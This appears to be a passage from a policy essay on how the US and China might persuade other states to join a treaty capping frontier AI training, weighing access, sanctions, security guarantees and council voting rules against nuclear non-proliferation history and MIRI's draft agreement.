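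A third supplier would make the promise more believable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that a group could preserve some choice. A cap on training might help such a group, because its models would only have to reach a fixed limit, not keep up with a moving frontier. But according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites, the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so the group would probably need their chips.

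### A right to start again

The treaty could also release a country from its limits if its access stopped for, say, 90 days. This would address the timing problem directly, but only if the country were still able to use that freedom. To do so, it would need to keep a skilled team working on permitted models and a large data centre under inspection. In the invented example, the powers keep their promise as long as the country could catch up within about 5.6 years.

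Preserving that ability would weaken the powers' control. Several countries would stay permanently close to building what the treaty prohibits, and one that wanted to leave might provoke a dispute to claim that its access had stopped. MIRI's draft would instead require a departing member to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

An independent panel would have to decide whether access had stopped and who was to blame. Recipients would want equal votes on it, as developing countries have in the Multilateral Fund. The release from the limits could also come in steps. A short interruption might allow somewhat larger training runs, and only a long one would end the limits completely. This would give the powers time to restore access before the country built anything dangerous.

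A country with no serious AI programme would gain almost nothing from a right to resume one, so it would have to rely on a trust fund, a reserve or a second supplier.

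## When access is not enough, do pressure, security guarantees or a vote bring states in?

A near-frontier country may value its own AI programme above any access the two powers would plausibly offer. The powers would then have to change something else in the participation condition. Pressure raises the penalty for refusing (*P*). Protection from attack adds a benefit that access does not provide. A vote gives the country some control over how the limits change and whether the powers keep their promises, which may raise *p*.

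### Rewards for most, threats for a few

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-documented case of two rivals jointly pressing other countries to give up a technology. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to combine two rival views of the treaty, as a grand bargain and as a cartel in which the nuclear powers forced everyone else to forgo nuclear weapons. In the model, nuclear weapons stay rare only if the superpowers collude to coerce some countries, and they can manage that only if most others comply willingly.

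The same threat can succeed or fail depending on how many governments expect others to defy it. Suppose there are ten countries like the invented near-frontier one, which would sign once the penalty for refusing reached 1.9. Suppose also that the two powers can inflict penalties worth 6 in total, split evenly among the countries that refuse. If three refuse, each faces a penalty of 2 and would do better to sign. If all ten refuse, each faces only 0.6 and can safely stay out.

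Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the early spread of the bomb, which had disrupted both superpowers' alliances. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whose review Maddux and Macdonald (2017) summarise in *Article Review Forum 68*, gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also thinks both sides needed to stabilise Europe once their arsenals were roughly equal. If Nuti is right, the collusion depended on Cold War conditions that may have no equivalent in AI.

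The superpowers treated countries differently. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, argues that countries with little to lose, such as Mexico and Peru, joined on the treaty's standard terms, while those with more to lose needed separate deals. When South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there, but promised to keep its troops in the country. A few countries were too hard to persuade, so the superpowers left them out and penalised them.

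Verdier's model also shows a drawback of threats. Suppose a country would gain 5, after costs, by building a forbidden weapon. It joins if the reward for joining and the penalty for refusing add up to at least 5. But it could also join, cheat, and keep the reward unless inspectors catch it.

| | Penalty for refusing is 2 | Penalty for refusing is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed to make the country join | 3 | 1 |
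| Penalty needed to deter cheating, if inspectors catch 80% of cheats | 3.25 | 5.25 |
| Penalty needed to deter cheating, if inspectors catch 50% of cheats | 7 | 9 |

Threatening outsiders more harshly saves money on rewards, but it brings in reluctant members who have little to lose by cheating. That is a serious problem for AI because inspectors might miss a secret site with 1,000 chips.

An AI pact would need to include even the countries that are hardest to persuade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived with India, Israel and Pakistan outside it, but a single near-frontier country outside an AI pact could undo its limits on frontier AI.

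Verdier assumes that the nuclear powers act together, which they no longer do. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that joint sanctions hurt more because the target cannot turn to another supplier. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement with Iran and supported UN sanctions on North Korea. But the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, and Russia came to rely on Iranian and North Korean weapons after invading Ukraine in 2022. Russia now opposes American efforts to restrain both countries' nuclear programmes. A third country under pressure from Washington and Beijing could reasonably hope that their cooperation would break down too.

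### Sanctions deter better than they reverse

Nicholas Miller of Brown University reported in the mid-2010s that nearly a dozen countries began trying to build nuclear weapons between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had started since. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) attributes part of this decline to American sanctions, which Congress made a credible threat in the late 1970s. After that, countries that depended on the United States mostly did not start weapons programmes. Those that still did were isolated and had less to lose, so the sanctions that Washington imposed usually failed. Counting only the cases where Washington imposed sanctions makes them look less effective than they were.

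Miller also finds that sanctions since the late 1970s have not stopped programmes already under way. This is discouraging for an AI pact, because near-frontier countries already have chips, researchers and often companies training models. But according to Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), a credible threat can stop a running programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, as Taiwan did. Many near-frontier countries depend on imported chips much as Taiwan depended on imported reactor fuel. The two powers would still do better to announce penalties early, before more governments have programmes to defend.

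Threats work only if a country can escape the penalty by complying. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the US think tank CNAS, Miller argues that Washington has badly weakened the assurance that compliance brings relief. Libya gave up its programmes for nuclear and other banned weapons in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal promises about its security. Eight years later, the United States backed a NATO air campaign that helped overthrow its government. Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 even though the evidence showed that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. A government deciding whether to close its AI laboratories would know about both cases.

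American pressure often took milder forms. Gibbons's 2022 book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* lists routine diplomacy, direct requests between leaders, offers of help and coercion. According to Shaw's review, *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (2022), Gibbons finds that these efforts work better on countries with close ties to the American-led order. Cuba had no such ties, but it joined the treaty in 2002 after John Bolton, a senior US official, made an unsubstantiated claim that it had a biological weapons programme. With war against Iraq approaching, the claim suggested that Cuba might be attacked too. North Korea also felt threatened at the time, but it left the treaty.

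If Gibbons is right about close ties, the United States and China could persuade more countries together than either could alone. The United States has more influence over Canada, for example, and China has more over Pakistan. But few near-frontier countries depend mainly on China.

### From withheld chips to sabotage

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes penalties for countries that stay outside its agreement, and stronger action against any country that tries to build superintelligence. The table's third column is a judgement about where each measure would have the most effect.

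| Measure | Intended effect | Where it would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment | Existing chips wear out without replacement | Near-frontier countries that import chips |
| Banning imports of outsiders' AI services | Companies outside the agreement lose customers | Countries that hope to export AI |
| Economic sanctions and visa bans | Refusal harms the wider economy | Countries that trade heavily with either power |
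| Cyberattacks on prohibited projects | The project slows down or fails | Countries that already have enough chips |
| Seizing or disabling hardware | The project stops | The same countries, as a last resort |

The import ban would also help keep members in the coalition. Without it, companies outside the agreement could undercut members' companies by ignoring its rules, and the members' companies might then lobby their governments to leave. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would also risk arrest, and the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research.

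The most forceful measures are least credible against the states where the powers would most need them. France and India have nuclear weapons, so neither Washington nor Beijing could seize a data centre there without risking nuclear war. The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to defiance, but North Korea built a bomb under heavy sanctions. Iraq began hiding its nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor, and an attack on a large AI data centre might likewise lead a government to build several small ones that inspectors could not find.

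Penalties of this kind would fall on countries that had never agreed to the limits. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Refusing to sell chips is usually lawful, because no country has a general right to buy them. But the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which France, Britain and Russia could each veto.

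The MIRI team replies that a single project outside the agreement could cancel out every member's restraint. It thinks deploying even one superintelligence that did not share human interests would be more dangerous than nuclear war. On this view, a country that builds such a system imposes a risk on billions of people who never consented to it.

The reply is strong if the danger is real and the project is close to causing it. It is much weaker as a reason to attack a country for training above the draft's deliberately low cap, which dozens of models had already passed by 2025 without disaster. It can therefore justify withholding chips from a country that passes the cap, but using force would require much better evidence of what the project was about to produce. The draft would also leave the two powers to judge that evidence, although both would benefit from disabling a competitor.

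### What West Germany and Ukraine received

Some countries want a powerful technology mainly because they are afraid. Two cases from the Cold War and its aftermath show what happened when great powers offered such countries protection.

| | West Germany | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| What others promised | Defence by NATO, American troops and a voice in nuclear planning | Respect for its borders, consultation and help in approaching the UN Security Council |
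| What it gave up | The option of building its own nuclear weapons | The Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory |
| What followed | The protection lasted, and Germany never built a bomb | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022 |

West Germany renounced developing nuclear weapons on its territory in 1954 as a condition of joining NATO, according to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024). It then received perhaps the strongest American commitment any ally has had, including hundreds of thousands of troops, but its leaders remained interested in a bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that protection was not enough, because an ally can never be sure it will last, and that Washington also had to threaten to abandon West Germany if it pursued a bomb. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, reports Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 countries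 under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

Miller finds the case convincing but asks what reassured the West Germans. Troops and consultation may not have been enough. The United States had also proposed a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with multinational crews, which would have given West Germany limited influence over the use of the weapons. When President Johnson dropped the plan, Bonn again showed interest in a bomb. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group later gave West Germany a greater voice while closing off the option of an independent arsenal, according to AICGS's *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020).

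Domestic politics mattered too. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes a coalition government so divided that it postponed the decision. In early 1969 the defence minister denied that West Germany had any plan to produce nuclear weapons, but the country did not sign until November, two months after an election brought Willy Brandt to power, and ratified only in 1975. American pressure may therefore explain West Germany's decision to give up the option of nuclear weapons better than it explains the timing of its signature.

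Ukraine received much less. It inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it wanted security guarantees in return for giving the weapons up. The United States refused to promise military force and offered "assurances" instead, as CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* explains. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. Washington also paid to destroy missiles and bombers. Russia supplied reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, but later broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

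Ukraine might not have been safer if it had kept its nuclear weapons. The warheads had a short life, most of the facilities for maintaining them were in Russia, and Ukraine's economy was shrinking. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian interviewed in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022), adds that the long-range missiles were poorly suited to deterring a neighbour. Budjeryn still thinks that disarming was right. But other governments may remember only that Ukraine disarmed and Russia invaded, and Budjeryn expects such assurances to be worth much less in future negotiations.

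West Germany's protection was more reliable than Ukraine's. American soldiers were already in West Germany, and abandoning them would have seriously harmed the United States. Ukraine depended partly on a promise from Russia, which was also its main threat, while West Germany did not have to rely on Soviet goodwill.

### Protection against AI attacks

An AI bargain could offer members shared defensive systems, such as models that find and repair flaws in their software, early warning of AI-run cyberattacks, and help detecting dangerous biological designs. European banks and Indian payment companies asked for access to Mythos in 2026 to find and repair such flaws. A defensive system would also take longer to become obsolete if the two powers had stopped developing more advanced models.

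However, the best defensive tools can also be used for attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can find them in a neighbour's. The powers could reduce that risk by running the systems through monitored services, but a country would lose its protection if they switched the service off. Stationing the systems and some of the supplier's engineers in the country would make a cutoff slower and harder, much as stationing troops in West Germany made it harder for the United States to abandon the country.

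In the invented example, the near-frontier country is 1.9 short of joining. If promised protection had a 70 per cent chance of being delivered, it would have to be worth about 2.7 to close the gap, nearly as much as the access on offer. If memories of Ukraine lowered that chance to 20 per cent, it would have to be worth 9.5.

A security guarantee is less useful as an offer to an existing ally. Canada already has American protection through NATO, so a promise of more would change little. Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection, as Gerzhoy says it did with West Germany, but that would be pressure rather than a new benefit. India is not a formal ally of either power, and its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their disputed border in 2020, so it would have little reason to trust a Chinese promise not to use AI against it.

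India might accept American protection instead, but China would have to tolerate it. There is a precedent in NATO's nuclear sharing, which Moscow thought violated the spirit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Moscow muted its criticism after the treaty took effect, according to the PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025). Beijing would probably accept defensive software in India more easily than Moscow accepted nuclear weapons in West Germany, provided it could check that the software was defensive.

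A security guarantee would do little to bring in a country that wants AI for income or prestige. France, for example, has its own nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO, so fear of attack is unlikely to be its main reason for building AI.

### A seat is cheaper than a veto

Scher and colleagues want few governments besides the United States and China to hold vetoes on the council in MIRI's draft, so that the council can change the rules quickly as algorithms improve. In an emergency, the draft's technical body could tighten the limits immediately, and the tighter limits would last 30 days unless the council objected.

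A larger council need not be much slower if its new members get votes rather than vetoes. Suppose the limits need tightening, and each government independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing.

| Decision rule | Chance that the change passes |
|---|---|
| Two powers, each with a veto | 64% |
| Five members, each with a veto | 33% |
| Fifteen members, each with a veto | 4% |
| Fifteen members, two-thirds majority, no vetoes | 94% |
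| Both powers agree, plus a majority of 13 other members | 64% |

Under the last rule, third countries could block a change only by acting together, which hardly hinders the two powers in this example. In practice it would hinder them more, because governments do not decide independently. Most third countries might oppose a tighter limit for the same reason, such as the damage to their own AI companies. The powers would then have to persuade them, compensate them or leave a dangerous gap open. The two-thirds rule would be faster, but the other members could outvote both powers, which neither is likely to accept.

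The United States and China might keep their vetoes over training thresholds but give third countries an equal say over money and access, as donors and recipients have in the ozone treaty's fund. This would make it harder for the two powers to cut benefits quietly, but it would not satisfy governments that want influence over what those powers build.

Council seats for near-frontier countries would help win over those whose restraint matters most, but would also reward governments for starting AI programmes. Elected seats for each region would avoid that incentive and give user countries a voice, but a country such as France might then have no seat when the council voted on its laboratories.

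### Resentment of a permanent hierarchy

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear members caused resentment from the start. Former West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer called the treaty a "death sentence" for his country, and the tabloid *Bild* called it a diktat, according to *American Affairs*. Campbell Craig writes in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024) that many governments in the Global South see the treaty as a way to keep the world divided between nuclear haves and have-nots.

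The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for only 25 years, which gave its non-nuclear members strong leverage because they could threaten to let it expire. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. In Gibbons's account, as S. M. Amadae summarises it in the roundtable, the United States split the opposition partly by persuading South Africa not to support Indonesia's demands on disarmament. The non-nuclear states received no legally binding commitments in return, and they had much less to bargain with at later reviews.

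Despite the resentment, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so members evidently still prefer the treaty to the alternatives. Gibbons nevertheless expects the charge of hypocrisy to weaken it over time, particularly if American power declines. Miller, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that the nuclear powers will take disarmament more seriously than they have before. So far, discontented members have mostly stayed in and resisted new obligations. Egypt, for example, has long refused the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. Many non-nuclear states have also backed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

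Such resistance would harm an AI treaty more than a nuclear one. A nuclear treaty can keep the same basic prohibition for decades, but limits on AI training have to change as algorithms improve. Members that felt treated as inferiors might stay and keep collecting their benefits but oppose every tighter threshold or new inspection.

An AI pact could be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same cap on training as everyone else. But they would start with the most advanced models, and a freeze would preserve their lead. If they also held the only vetoes, other countries would be accepting a lasting disadvantage they had no power to change.

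Payment does not necessarily make up for having no say. Budjeryn says that recognition as the warheads' rightful owner mattered as much to Ukraine in the 1990s as the fuel it received for giving them up. A near-frontier country might likewise accept money for closing its laboratories and still object to letting only two governments decide when they could reopen. Politicians could easily campaign on that objection, even if the bargain was making the country richer.

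A fixed term would give members a regular chance to renegotiate, and clear conditions for joining the council would make the hierarchy less permanent. Both changes would weaken the two powers' control, because members could demand more at each renewal and every new veto on the council would make the limits harder to tighten.
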